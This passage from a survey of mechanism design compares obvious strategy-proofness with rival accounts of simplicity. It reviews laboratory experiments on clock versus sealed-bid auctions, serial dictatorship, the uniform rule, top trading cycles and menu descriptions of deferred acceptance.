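Conversely, a game can have an obviously dominant strategy without being action-proof. Suppose a lone player chooses left or right and then up or down. Left then up pays $10, right then down pays $5, and the other two combinations pay nothing. Left then up is obviously dominant because nothing pays more than $10. But a player who will choose down at the second turn would do better to start with right, so the game is not action-proof.

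A mechanism can be both action-proof and obviously strategy-proof (OSP) without being strongly OSP. Strong OSP compares a bad later move in one case with a good later move in another, whereas action-proofness keeps the case fixed and OSP keeps the later moves fixed.

### An easy game that fails and a hard one that passes

Zhang uses a game to argue that comparing worst and best cases can make an easy decision look hard. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other player's. Raising your number by one earns you exactly one more, whatever the other player does, so 10 is always the best choice. But picking 10 could earn you as little as 10, if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 could earn you as much as 200, if the other player picks 10. Picking 10 is therefore not obviously dominant, and no strategy-proof game with the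 same outcomes is obviously strategy-proof. The game scores 11 on Nagel and Saitto's measure, the highest possible score with 11 options.

The result depends on the multiplier. If each player received their own number plus the other's, without multiplying by 20, the players could take turns raising their numbers by one until they chose to stop, which would be obviously strategy-proof. The player's decision is the same with either multiplier.

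A hard problem can also count as simple under these definitions. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has one solution, which pays $1, and every other way of filling the grid pays nothing. There are no other players and no chance moves, so the best and worst outcomes of each filling are the same. The solution is therefore strongly obviously dominant, and Nagel and Saitto's measure gives the puzzle the lowest score, 1. Having the player fill in one cell per turn doesn't change either result or make the puzzle easier.

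Searching through the possible fillings is the hard part, and Zhang's definition partly captures this difficulty. If two cells are wrong, correcting one still earns the player nothing, so comparing fillings that differ in one cell doesn't help the player find the right one. Chess fails Zhang's test for a similar reason, since White may have to correct two bad moves before the result improves.

### What a defender of obvious strategy-proofness can reply

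Solving a Sudoku requires no contingent reasoning, so the Sudoku example is not a problem for a theory about contingent reasoning. Li treats contingent reasoning as one of three difficulties, along with planning one's own moves and reasoning about others' beliefs, and writes that these are "not exhaustive of the ways that mechanisms can be simple or complex". On this view, obvious strategy-proofness measures one kind of simplicity, and a mechanism that has it can still be hard in other ways.

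The number game is a more direct challenge, since people can find the answer there without much contingent reasoning. A defender can reply that obvious strategy-proofness was meant to identify mechanisms that people can play without such reasoning, and that failing the test does not mean most people will make mistakes. The formula for the payoffs also makes the answer easier to find. If the players saw only a table of 121 payoffs, someone who did not compare the entries column by column might well pick 0 for the chance of getting 200. Zhang offers no experimental evidence on how people play these games, and Li warns that training in economics distorts experts' sense of what is easy.

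Zhang must also specify which strategies are neighbours, whereas Li's definition uses only the standard description of a game. The choice of neighbours can change the result. The clock auction passes if neighbours are exit prices one dollar apart, but fails if they are strategies that differ in a single decision. Suppose the bidder with a value of $3.50 plans to leave at $2 but would stay until $6 if still in after that. Changing only the decision at $2 risks a loss, and changing only a later decision has no effect, so no single change is an improvement. Zhang acknowledges that the theory does not specify which neighbours people actually consider or how hard each comparison is, or explain why bidders in second-price auctions usually bid too much rather than too little.

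Because the sealed-bid and clock auctions both satisfy the definition when neighbours are bids or exit prices one dollar apart, Zhang needs a further assumption to explain why people do better on the clock. Zhang's explanation is salience. Bidders on the clock directly face the choice between neighbouring bids, such as leaving at $6 or staying until $7, while bidders in a sealed-bid auction only submit a number. Zhang therefore predicts more truthful bidding whenever a format draws attention to such comparisons, even if it is not obviously strategy-proof. Experimenters have tried one such format, in which bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a rising clock that determines the result. Obvious strategy-proofness alone gives no reason to expect an improvement from this format.

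## The first laboratory test of obvious strategy-proofness

In August 2015, Li ran an experiment at Ohio State University to test whether people play dominant strategies more often when those strategies are obvious. The 144 students played in 36 groups of four, which stayed the same throughout. Li compared three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair are strategy-proof and implement the same choice rule, so standard theory predicts the same outcomes from both, but only one is obviously strategy-proof.

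Earlier comparisons of clock and second-price auctions had found similar results but involved few groups. Levin and colleagues compared two groups with two in 1987, and Harstad later compared five with three. People who play together repeatedly affect one another, so all the rounds played by one group count as one independent observation. Li had 18 groups on each side of every comparison.

### Three pairs of mechanisms

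Half of the groups began with ten rounds of the second-price auction and half with ten rounds of the clock auction. Subjects bid for a money prize, and its value to each of them was the sum of a random amount between $10 and $110 that was the same for the whole group and a random amount between $0 and $20 that was drawn separately for each person. Subjects knew only their own total. For example, if the common amount was $58 and the individual amounts were $3, $9, $14 and $18, the four values were $61, $67, $72 and $76. With truthful bidding, the person with a value of $76 would win at $72 and earn $4, about the average for a truthful winner under this design.

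Li built the values this way partly to replicate the 1987 experiment and partly to give everyone a reason to bid carefully. When values are unrelated, a bidder who draws a very low one will almost certainly lose and has little to gain from thinking about the bid. In Li's design, no two bidders' values could differ by more than $20.

In the second-price auction, subjects had 90 seconds to enter a bid between $0 and $150 and could revise it until time ran out. In the clock auction, the price started at a multiple of $25 just below the common amount, and the screen showed how many bidders remained. After each round of both formats, subjects saw the result, the bids in descending order, their own profit and the winner's profit.

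Many people have seen a rising-price auction before, and they might do better in one because it is familiar. Li therefore invented a variant that nobody could have seen before. It adds a random surcharge X, between $0 and $3, which subjects learned only after the auction. Each group played ten rounds of the variant in the same format it had already used.

- In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder wins only if their bid exceeds the second-highest bid by more than X, and then pays the second-highest bid plus X. Truthful bidding is still dominant, because bidders face a price that they cannot influence and win whenever their bid is above it.
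- In the clock version, the price keeps rising for another X dollars after only one bidder remains. That bidder wins only by staying until it stops. To keep bidders from noticing that they are alone, the screen shows "1 or 2" once two or fewer remain. Staying until the price reaches one's value is still obviously dominant.

Li then randomly reassigned the groups to one of two versions of serial dictatorship, again for ten rounds. Each round had four prizes, visible to everyone and drawn from six amounts between $0 and $1.25. Before choosing, players learned their own priority score, a random number from 1 to 10, and the player with the highest score came first. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and in the other they took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

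The prizes in a round add up to the same total however the players divide them, whereas bids in an auction can change the group's total earnings. Most theories of altruism or spite make different predictions for these two situations, so an advantage for the obviously strategy-proof mechanism in both would be hard to attribute to such motives.

Subjects received printed instructions, which the experimenter also read aloud. The instructions for the two kinds of mechanism were similar in length and difficulty, and both were written at roughly an American fifth-grade reading level. They did not mention dominant strategies or recommend a way to play, since subjects might have followed such a hint to please the experimenter. The students earned $37.54 on average for about 90 minutes, including $20 for taking part.

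### Measuring mistakes

For each auction, Li subtracted the second-highest value from the second-highest bid. The difference is zero when everyone bids truthfully, so it measures how far the price differs from the prediction. Suppose that in the example above the person with a value of $72 bids $80 and the others bid truthfully. The second-highest bid is now $76, so the error is $4. The overbidder wins, pays $76 and loses $4.

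The highest bid can't be used to compare overbidding in the two formats, because a clock auction does not reveal it. The price stops when the next-to-last bidder leaves, at $72 in the truthful case, so nobody can tell whether the winner planned to leave at $76 or at $100. The second-highest bid is the highest one that is always visible in both standard formats. Li also added up the errors in the second-, third- and fourth-highest bids, and the gap between the formats was even wider. In the first five rounds this sum averaged $32.63 in the second-price auction and $9.89 in the clock auction.

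In the serial dictatorships, Li counted the games that ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy. One player's mistake could be enough to change the outcome, but mistakes that didn't change it weren't counted.

### What the subjects did

The table gives the average size of the auction errors, ignoring their direction, and the share of serial dictatorships with the wrong outcome.

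| Mechanism | Rounds | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

Errors in the sealed-bid auctions were two to three times as large as in the clock auctions, and all six differences in the table are statistically significant. In the second-price auction, even the later errors exceeded the roughly $4 that a truthful winner could expect to earn. Prices were 31 percentage points more likely to fall within $2 of the prediction in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction, and 28 points more likely with the surcharge. The clock's advantage therefore does not depend on people having seen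 the exact format, although the groups that played the clock auction with the surcharge had just played ten ordinary clock auctions.

Errors in the second-price auction shrank with practice, but bidders went from making large mistakes in both directions to mostly overbidding, like the subjects in Kagel and Levin's study. Prices averaged $1.59 below the prediction in the first five rounds, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, and $4.22 above it in the last five. In the clock auction, average prices stayed within a dollar of the prediction in both halves.

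Over all ten rounds, 36 per cent of the serial dictatorships with lists produced the wrong outcome, against 7 per cent of those in which players took turns. Players put 29 per cent of lists in the wrong order but made only 2.6 per cent of picks wrongly. Li warns that this second comparison is unfair, because a ranked list gives a player more ways to go wrong than a single pick. He therefore worked out which prize each player would have received from the submitted list at that player's turn. By this measure, 17.8 per cent of choices with lists were wrong in the first five rounds and 10.7 per cent in the last five, still well above the 2.6 per cent with turn-taking.

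A referee asked whether the result would hold with higher stakes and a single attempt. In February 2017, Li ran the two serial dictatorships again with 404 new participants, who played once for prizes of up to $15, twelve times the original amounts. The wrong outcome occurred in 40 per cent of games with lists and 8 per cent of games with turns. A third of the lists ranked the prizes in the wrong order, and the people who submitted them earned $2.30 less on average than they would have with a truthful list. Participants who had taken a game theory course submitted incorrect lists about as often as the rest (34 and 33 per cent).

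### Theories that predict something else

The theories of bounded rationality that economists use most often cannot explain these results. Level-k models and cursed equilibrium predict almost no mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism, because they attribute players' errors to mistaken beliefs about rivals. The same is true of cognitive hierarchy models, in which players think their rivals are a mixture of people who reason less deeply than they do. It is also true of analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which players group different situations together and expect rivals to behave in each one as they do on average across the group.

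Quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. The theory might therefore suit the second-price auction, where a small overbid costs little on average. But in games with several moves, its standard version has players err independently at every move, so a clock bidder can err at every price.

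A bidder who leaves the auction cannot return, so small chances of leaving too early add up. If a bidder whose value is far above the current price correctly stays in 99 per cent of the time at each 25-cent step, the chance that the bidder is still in after 100 steps, when the price has risen only $25, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. A bidder who mistakenly stays too long gets another chance to leave at the next price. The theory therefore predicts that clock bidders will drop out far too soon. Li proves that, as the price steps become finer, the predicted closing price approaches the bottom of the range, however strongly payoffs guide people's choices.

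The auctions in the experiment had too many possible strategies for Li to compute the prediction, so he computed it for simpler ones with four bidders and values up to $20. When payoffs had no influence on choices, the predicted average price error was $4.57 in the second-price auction and $11.61 in the clock auction. When payoffs had the strongest influence he tried, the errors were $0.91 and $2.67. The predicted error was larger in the clock auction at every setting, almost entirely because of early exits, but the real subjects did better in the clock auction and showed no general tendency to leave early. A theory in which errors are linked from one price to the next might fit, but Li objects that such additions could fit almost any result.

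Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, reanalyse Li's data and argue that some subjects in the serial dictatorships may have put their lists out of order deliberately. In their model, submitting a list creates expectations, and falling short of them hurts more than exceeding them pleases. Someone with a low priority score who ranks $1.25 first has a small hope of getting it and will probably be disappointed. Ranking a smaller prize first makes the result more predictable but lowers the average payment.

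The pattern of mistakes partly fits this account. With the highest priority score, 91 per cent of lists were in the right order, but with the lowest score only 61 per cent were, and 21 per cent had the smallest prize at the top. That is the most expensive mistake a player can make, so people who are careless only when little is at stake would be unlikely to make it. In the model, however, subjects deliberately misorder their lists only if losses weigh more than three times as much as gains, and the estimated average weight is about two. Dreyfuss and colleagues therefore conclude that people differ widely and that a minority dislike losses much more than average.

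Loss aversion also predicts that these mistakes will disappear when players take turns, because a player who picks a prize gets it for certain and cannot be disappointed. Li's two serial dictatorships therefore cannot distinguish this theory from obvious strategy-proofness. The difference matters to a designer. If people misorder their lists because they don't see that ranking truthfully is safe, a good explanation might help them. If they do it to avoid disappointment, an explanation may not help, since they may already understand the rules.

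### What the design cannot separate

Nor can the auctions show which property of the clock helps bidders. Moving from sealed bids to a clock changes several things at once:

- Clock bidders decide while the price is rising, when they have already ruled out winning at a lower price. Sealed bidders decide beforehand.
- Clock bidders watch the price climb towards their value and past it, whereas sealed bidders see only a box for a number.
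- A clock bidder makes a long series of choices between staying and leaving, and a sealed bidder makes one choice among hundreds of possible bids.
- The clock shows how many rivals are left, and its starting price is a clue to the common part of everyone's value.

Obvious strategy-proofness depends on when bidders make their decisions and what they know at that point. A rising price display doesn't affect it if bidders have already committed to their bids, and the number of remaining rivals doesn't change the best strategy. But seeing either could still help bidders notice that they are about to pay too much.

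The surcharge auctions change the same features, so they test whether the clock's advantage extends to an unfamiliar format but not what causes it. The serial dictatorships have a similar problem. Zhang points out that a player choosing between two remaining prizes is in effect comparing two lists that differ only in the order of those prizes. Taking turns therefore draws attention to the comparison that reveals the most common mistake with lists, which is swapping the two best prizes. On Zhang's account, this could help players even if obviousness did not. In all three pairs, the obviously strategy-proof mechanism also unfolds over time, and Li did not include a mechanism with only one of these properties.

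A smaller difficulty is that the same four people play together for ten rounds. A bidder could in principle leave early in the hope that others will do the same in later rounds, so truthful bidding is no longer strictly dominant over the whole session. Li has to assume that subjects treated each round separately. The single-round experiment avoids this problem for serial dictatorship but not for the auctions.

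Li calls the results "only preliminary evidence" that obvious dominance sorts mechanisms correctly by difficulty. Which feature of the clock helps bidders follow their dominant strategy matters for auction design. If it is the timing of decisions, bidders must take part while the auction runs, but if it is mainly the sight of a rising price, an auctioneer could collect sealed bids in advance and play the clock back to the bidders afterwards.

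## Which feature of the clock auction improves bidding

In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch test the features of Li's clock auction by changing one at a time. They ran the experiment in Berlin in late 2017 with Li's random values, his screens and a translation of his instructions, and they added three formats that lie between his two.

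### Five formats

| Format | How people bid | What they see before the result | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Sealed bid | Nothing | 72 |
| Passive clock, exits hidden | Sealed bid | A rising price | 68 |
| Passive clock, exits shown | Sealed bid | A rising price and the number of bidders left | 72 |
| Live clock, exits hidden | Stay or leave as the price rises | A rising price | 64 |
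| Live clock, exits shown | Stay or leave as the price rises | A rising price and the number of bidders left | 64 |

A passive clock starts after everyone has submitted a sealed bid. Bidders watch the price rise, and the computer drops each bidder when the price reaches their bid. Nobody can change their bid once the clock starts, so this is still a second-price auction, which is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof. eBay's proxy bidding is similar. A bidder names a maximum, and the site bids for them up to that amount.

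Both live clocks are obviously strategy-proof. When the screen hides rivals' exits, choosing when to leave amounts to choosing a bid. The only remaining difference from the passive clock with hidden exits is that passive bidders commit to a bid before the price starts to rise. Obvious strategy-proofness depends on this difference.

Each of the 340 subjects played in only one format, with ten ordinary auctions followed by ten with Li's random surcharge. They competed in groups of four for prizes worth up to €130 and earned €24 on average. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured errors by the average absolute difference between bids and values. They left out winning bids, which cannot be observed in a live clock auction, and counted any sealed bid below the clock's starting price as equal to that price, because no clock bidder could leave at a lower one. Subjects in the two original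 formats behaved almost exactly as Li's had.

### How much each feature contributes

After the first three rounds, errors were much smaller on the live clock with visible exits than in the second-price auction. The three features account for the difference as follows:

- Showing a passive clock, with exits hidden, removes about 50 per cent of it.
- Letting people bid live removes another 12 per cent, which is not statistically significant.
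- Showing exits during live bidding removes the rest, almost 40 per cent.

Zhang reports the same three figures, and they match the original. But they understate the effect of live bidding in two ways.

The percentages exclude the first three rounds, when live bidding helped most. In the first round, the average error was €12 to €15 in the three sealed-bid formats and €6 to €10 on the two live clocks. Most of these early errors were bids below value. The passive clock could not improve the first bid, because subjects submitted it before they had seen any clock. Across all ten ordinary auctions, live bidding reduced the average error by €2.81 when exits were hidden and by €3.71 when they were visible. Both reductions are highly significant.

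The advantage of live bidding shrank when Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch compared each round on the passive clock with the previous round on the live clock, so that both groups had watched the same number of clocks. It fell to €0.71 with hidden exits, which is not significant, and to €1.22 with visible exits, which is still significant.

Each feature's share also depends on the order in which one adds them. Showing exits on the passive clock removes about 25 per cent of the original difference, and live bidding then removes about another 25 per cent. Live bidding therefore contributes about twice as much when people can see their rivals leave. Conversely, news of exits significantly reduced errors in the ten ordinary auctions only for people who could still act on it.

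The direction of errors also differed between formats. Subjects at first bid too low in every format, but they later began to bid too high only in the plain second-price auction. Eventually about 40 per cent of bids there exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with less than 20 per cent in each of the other formats. By the tenth round, overbidding was three times as common as underbidding in the second-price auction. On the passive clock with hidden exits, underbidding was about twice as common as overbidding.

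### What this does to the theory

From the third round on, the two passive clocks and the live clock with hidden exits performed about equally well. This conflicts with the theory as Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch read it, which predicts that any obviously strategy-proof format will beat any merely strategy-proof one. The live clock with visible exits did better than the one with hidden exits, although both are obviously strategy-proof. If difficulty with contingent reasoning were the main obstacle, errors should fall sharply when bidding becomes live, and a passive clock should make no difference.

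They grant that the theory correctly identifies the clock auction as the easier format, and object only to its requirement that bidding be live. This is consistent with a weaker version of Li's claim, that obvious strategy-proofness predicts in which of two formats people will play better but is not the only cause of the difference. In the first round, before bidders had any feedback, only the obviously strategy-proof formats had an advantage. This supports the weaker version, because Li's theory is about recognizing a dominant strategy, not learning it from practice.

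Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch reply that rising-price auctions may simply be more familiar. In the unfamiliar surcharge auctions, live bidding brought no advantage even in the first round, although subjects had played ten ordinary auctions by then.

Experiments that changed how much bidders lose by overbidding provide further evidence for obviousness. According to Zhang, these changes strongly affected bids in second-price auctions but had little effect in clock auctions. People who recognize a dominant strategy should follow it however little they lose by departing from it, and clock bidders came closer to doing so.

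Replacing live bidding with a passive clock would improve only the bids people make after watching the clock. A one-time bidder would need practice rounds first, and Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggest trial auctions against robots.

### Learning, step-by-step thinking and neighbouring bids

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people "do not look for dominance" but have to discover it from feedback, and that how the feedback is presented matters a great deal. They support this with a statistical model in which bidders either compare all possible bids at once or start low and keep asking whether to go one step higher. Comparing all bids at once best describes bidding in the plain second-price auction, while going step by step best describes bidding in every format with a clock, even the passive ones.

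The model also gives a possible reason why the clock reduces overbidding. In all formats, subjects seemed to understand that bidding too low is a mistake, but not that bidding too high is. With sealed bids and no clock, this pushes bids up. Someone who thinks in steps may stop by mistake at any step, which pulls bids back down.

One estimate from the model fits poorly with Li's explanation. Obvious dominance requires bidders to judge their options from the point they have reached, but subjects on the live clocks weighed the risk of a loss as if they were still at the start. Suppose a bidder with a value of €50 is still in the auction when the price reaches €55. Before the auction, the chance that one more step would cause a loss at exactly this price was tiny, but it is much larger once the price is there.

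Zhang's explanation, that a clock draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, extends to the passive clock, which plays out each bid price by price. It also explains why passive bidders lag about one round behind live bidders, because they see the comparison only after their first bid. Zhang concedes that this effect cannot be distinguished from ordinary learning in the passive clock. An older experiment by Harstad suggests that attention to single prices is not enough. His subjects marked each price on a list as acceptable or unacceptable, and the highest acceptable price became their bid in a second-price auction. They bid too low, and their bids varied widely.

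None of these readings predicts the effect of seeing rivals leave. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that subjects on the live clock with visible exits made errors about €1.55 smaller if a rival's exit price in the previous auction had been within €2 of their own value. They found no such effect in the other formats. They thought of this test only after seeing the data, so the result is a hypothesis for a new experiment to test. Zhang cites a similar finding by Kagel and Levin from 2009, in which people bidding for several units in Ausubel's auction came closer to truthful bidding when they saw rivals drop out.

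### An obviously strategy-proof procedure that did not help

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) tests the theory outside auctions, in the problem of dividing a fixed amount of something that people can have too much of. Suppose two teaching assistants must share 20 hours of tutoring, and each has an ideal number of hours. Under the uniform rule, both get 10 hours if both want at least 10 or both want at most 10. Otherwise, the one whose ideal is closer to 10 gets it and the other gets the rest. If they want 17 and 5 hours, they get 15 and 5. If they want 3 and 13, they get 7 and 13.

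In the experiment, each subject earned 20 points minus the distance between their share and their ideal. Reporting one's ideal is a dominant strategy under the uniform rule, but not an obviously dominant one. Someone whose ideal is 5 might report 5 and get 10 units, for 15 points. They might instead report 4 and, if the other person reports 15, get 5 units, for 20 points.

Brown and colleagues compared four mechanisms, with 160 subjects who each played 12 rounds in one of them:

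- In the direct mechanism, both people report an ideal amount without seeing the other's report.
- In the sequential mechanism, the second person sees the first person's report. The first person has no dominant strategy.
- In the feedback mechanism, both can keep changing their reports until time runs out. They see the other's current report and what each of their own possible reports would earn against it. Only the final reports count.
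- In the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, both start with 10 units and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one asks for 9 and the other for 11, their shares move apart by one unit at a time until one of them stops the process or has nothing left. Otherwise, both keep 10.

In the last mechanism, moving towards one's ideal is safe because one can stop at any time.

| Mechanism | Subjects | Rounds with the uniform outcome | Best replies to the other's actual play |
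|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52 | 49% | 71% |
| Sequential | 38 | 54% | 61% (first), 86% (second) |
| Obviously strategy-proof | 46 | 44% | 62% |
| Feedback | 24 | 74% | 88% |

The feedback mechanism was clearly the best, although it has the same dominant strategy as the direct one and is not obviously strategy-proof. People's provisional reports predicted their final ones well, so each person knew what they were responding to. The reports also kept changing, and in 73 per cent of rounds a person's true ideal was the only report that would have been best against everything the other person had shown. This was true in only 13 per cent of cases for second movers in the sequential mechanism, who saw a single fixed report. So people could see from experience that reporting truthfully was safe, as Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's learning account would suggest.

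The obviously strategy-proof mechanism did no better than the direct one, and the small difference between them is not significant. Three features of the design seem to have hurt its performance.

- **The first move decides too much.** Subjects made the right first move only 57 per cent of the time. A mistake by either person often ended the process at once with 10 units each.
- **People were slow to stop.** Subjects who had reached their ideal stopped only 61 per cent of the time, and those moving away from it only 28 per cent.
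- **Mistakes accumulate.** Subjects who were moving towards their ideal continued about 95 per cent of the time, but some rounds required seven correct decisions in a row.

These mistakes add up when the ideals are 4 and 16. Both people must make the right first move (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32), each must then continue five times (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and at least one must stop at the right point (1 − 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.85). If mistakes are independent, all of this would happen roughly 16 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 20 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the direct mechanism and 58 per cent with feedback.

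Clock auctions also involve many decisions, but a bidder who leaves too early removes only themselves, and often would have lost anyway. Here, one person's mistake ends the process for both. The direct mechanism can still produce the right division after many mistakes. When the ideals are 3 and 4, more than half of all possible pairs of reports lead to it.

The obviously strategy-proof mechanism looks better when decisions are counted one at a time. Subjects chose the action that fits their dominant strategy 68 per cent of the time in this mechanism, while 35 per cent of reports in the direct mechanism were truthful. But this comparison favours the step-by-step format, because a random choice among two or three actions is right far more often than a random choice among 21 reports.

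The experiment has limits. Only 24 people in two sessions used the feedback mechanism. The sessions with the obviously strategy-proof mechanism took place in 2021, almost four years after the others. Subjects also knew each other's ideals, which made it easier to guess a good reply without looking for a dominant strategy.

### Picking objects one at a time

Some matching procedures cannot be obviously strategy-proof, but researchers have tried to give them the features people like about taking turns. In *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020), each participant picks one object from a menu. Participants whose pick is later rejected pick again from a smaller menu, and everyone receives their last pick. For example, if Ann and Ben both pick Hill in a serial dictatorship of this kind and Ann has higher priority, Ben then chooses between Park and Lake.

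Bó and Hakimov suspected that picking a favourite helps people more than obvious dominance does, partly because of their earlier experiment with deferred acceptance. More students applied in their true order of preference when they applied to one college at a time than when they submitted lists, although applying in that order was not a dominant strategy in the one-at-a-time version.

Their new experiment compared ranked lists, tentative picks and obviously strategy-proof procedures. Zhang gives the rates of truthful play:

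| Choice rule | Ranked lists | Tentative picks | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities without cycles | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities with cycles | 35% | 55% | Impossible |

Tentative picks increased truthful play significantly in top trading cycles but not in serial dictatorship. The obviously strategy-proof procedures produced even more truthful play, which picking alone cannot explain. But participants did not end up with better objects under these procedures than under tentative picks. With tentative picks, failing to pick a favourite that they would have lost anyway does not change what they get, while picking the wrong object when taking turns always leaves them with a worse one.

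Truthful play in the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles also depended on the kind of decision. Subjects took an object for certain 93 per cent of the time when that was the right action, but only 56 per cent passed when they should have waited for something better. This fits Pycia and Troyan's view that planning ahead is a separate difficulty.

*Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) offers the best evidence so far that obviousness has a benefit beyond that of a step-by-step format. Subjects were in groups of five, and each owned one of five objects arranged in a line, like work shifts ordered by time of day. Each subject had a favourite object and liked the others less the farther they were from it in either direction.

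The Crawler, a rule devised by Sophie Bade, lets people trade shifts only with their neighbours. Anyone who holds their favourite remaining shift keeps it and leaves. Two neighbours who each prefer the other's shift swap, and the process repeats. In the gradual version, participants first choose whether to stay, move earlier or move later, and after that only whether to stop or continue. If every step towards a person's favourite brings a better shift, continuing is safe and the gradual Crawler is obviously strategy-proof. With the same preferences, top trading cycles cannot be obviously strategy-proof when there are more than three people.

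Chernulich and colleagues ran the Crawler and top trading cycles, each with ranked lists and in gradual form, in 20 situations where all four formats would lead to the same allocation if everyone were truthful. The gradual Crawler produced the most efficient results, ahead of the Crawler with lists, but gradual top trading cycles did worse than its list version. Participants in both gradual formats learned equally often that their own attempt to get an object had failed, so neither this feedback nor the step-by-step format can explain the difference between the two.

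The gradual Crawler had the highest rate of truthful first choices but not the highest rate of truthful play from start to finish. Its questions were also easier, with at most three options at first and two afterwards. Chernulich and colleagues do not claim to have isolated obviousness as the cause. Zhang's account could explain the result too, since each decision to stop or continue is a comparison of two neighbouring shifts.

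### The direct comparisons so far

Zhang lists the experiments that compare formats with the same intended outcomes. The table includes the comparisons on that list between an obviously strategy-proof format and one that is only strategy-proof. It also includes further comparisons from the same experiments, the earlier auction studies and the Crawler.

| Study | Merely strategy-proof | Obviously strategy-proof | Result of the change |
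|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues; Harstad | Second-price auction | Live clock | Less overbidding |
| Li | Second-price auction, with and without surcharge | Live clock | Price errors less than half as large |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | Second-price auction | Live clock, exits shown | Smaller errors, with a narrowing gap |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | Passive clock, exits hidden | Live clock, exits hidden | Smaller errors at first, no significant difference after round 3 |
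| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | Passive clock, exits shown | Live clock, exits shown | Smaller errors at first, no significant difference from round 7 |
| Li, ten rounds | Serial dictatorship, lists | Taking turns | Right outcome: 64% → 93% |
| Li, one round | Serial dictatorship, lists | Taking turns | Right outcome: 60% → 92% |
| Bó and Hakimov | Serial dictatorship, lists | Taking turns | Truthful play: 72% → 98% |
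| Bó and Hakimov | Serial dictatorship, tentative picks | Taking turns | Truthful play: 75% → 98%, objects no better |
| Bó and Hakimov | Top trading cycles, lists | Step-by-step version | Truthful play: 56% → 77% |
| Brown and colleagues | Uniform rule, direct reports | Step-by-step version | Right outcome: 49% → 44%, not significant |
| Chernulich and colleagues | Crawler, lists | Gradual Crawler | More efficient results |

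The obviously strategy-proof format did better in most of these comparisons and worse only in the rationing experiment, by an insignificant margin. The concept therefore has a good record of predicting which format people will play better. The comparisons are weaker evidence about why, because in most of them the formats also differ in what people see, how many options they have or how much they learn along the way.

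In two rows of the table, the designs being compared come closest to differing only in obviousness. In the comparison of passive and live clocks with hidden exits, the benefit lasted only for the first few rounds. In the comparison of tentative picks and taking turns, truthful play rose by 23 percentage points, but participants did not receive better objects. An advantage that fades with practice still matters when people have only one attempt. In Li's one-round serial dictatorships, the gap between lists and turns was as large as in the repeated ones.

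## Explanations, advice and experience

A live clock auction requires bidders to take part while the price rises, and in most school systems no format makes deferred acceptance obviously strategy-proof. Organisers who must collect bids or ranked lists all at once can still change what they tell participants beforehand and how much practice they offer. Experimenters have tried new wordings of the rules, direct advice, quizzes and repeated play.

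### Two ways to state the same rule

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, suggest describing a mechanism to one participant at a time, in two steps. The first step uses only the other participants' reports to work out a menu, the set of outcomes this participant could get. The second step gives the participant whichever item on the menu their own report ranks highest. It is then simple to explain that truthful reporting is safe because the participant's report cannot change the menu, and a truthful report gets them the item they like best on it.

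For the second-price auction, the two kinds of description come out like this:

| Traditional description | Menu description |
|---|---|
| The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. | Your price is the highest bid among the other bidders. If your own bid is above your price, you buy the item at that price. Otherwise you get nothing and pay nothing. |

If the highest rival bid is $7, the menu is "the item for $7, or nothing". A bidder who values the item at $10 prefers the first option, and a bid of $10 selects it. If the highest rival bid is $10.60, the same bidder prefers to get nothing, and a bid of $10 selects that option too. With a bid of $11, the bidder would buy the item for $10.60, which is more than it is worth to them.

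Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description. A crude one can always be made by running the mechanism once for every report the participant could submit and writing down the results. But an applicant ranking ten schools would have to imagine more than 3.6 million runs, so the practical question is whether a mechanism has a menu description that people can follow.

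Gonczarowski and his co-authors found one for deferred acceptance. It runs the procedure without the applicant and with the schools making the offers. The applicant's menu consists of every school that prefers them to its match and every school with a free place. In the earlier example with three schools, leaving out Ann puts Ben at Hill and Cara at Park, and Lake stays empty. Hill prefers Ben to Ann, so Hill is not on her menu. Park prefers her to Cara, and Lake has room, so both are on it. Ann gets whichever of the two she ranks higher.

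This description treats each applicant separately, so it doesn't show that the results fit together and that two people will not receive the same place. The traditional description shows this clearly but makes it hard to see why truthful ranking is safe. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of simple descriptions of deferred acceptance, none can show both.

A menu description also presents a mechanism as a choice from a list, even when the mechanism has no obviously strategy-proof version. A choice from a list is the simplest kind of obviously strategy-proof mechanism. But the reader still has to submit a report before seeing the menu, so experiments are needed to show whether the wording helps.

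### A vote and an auction

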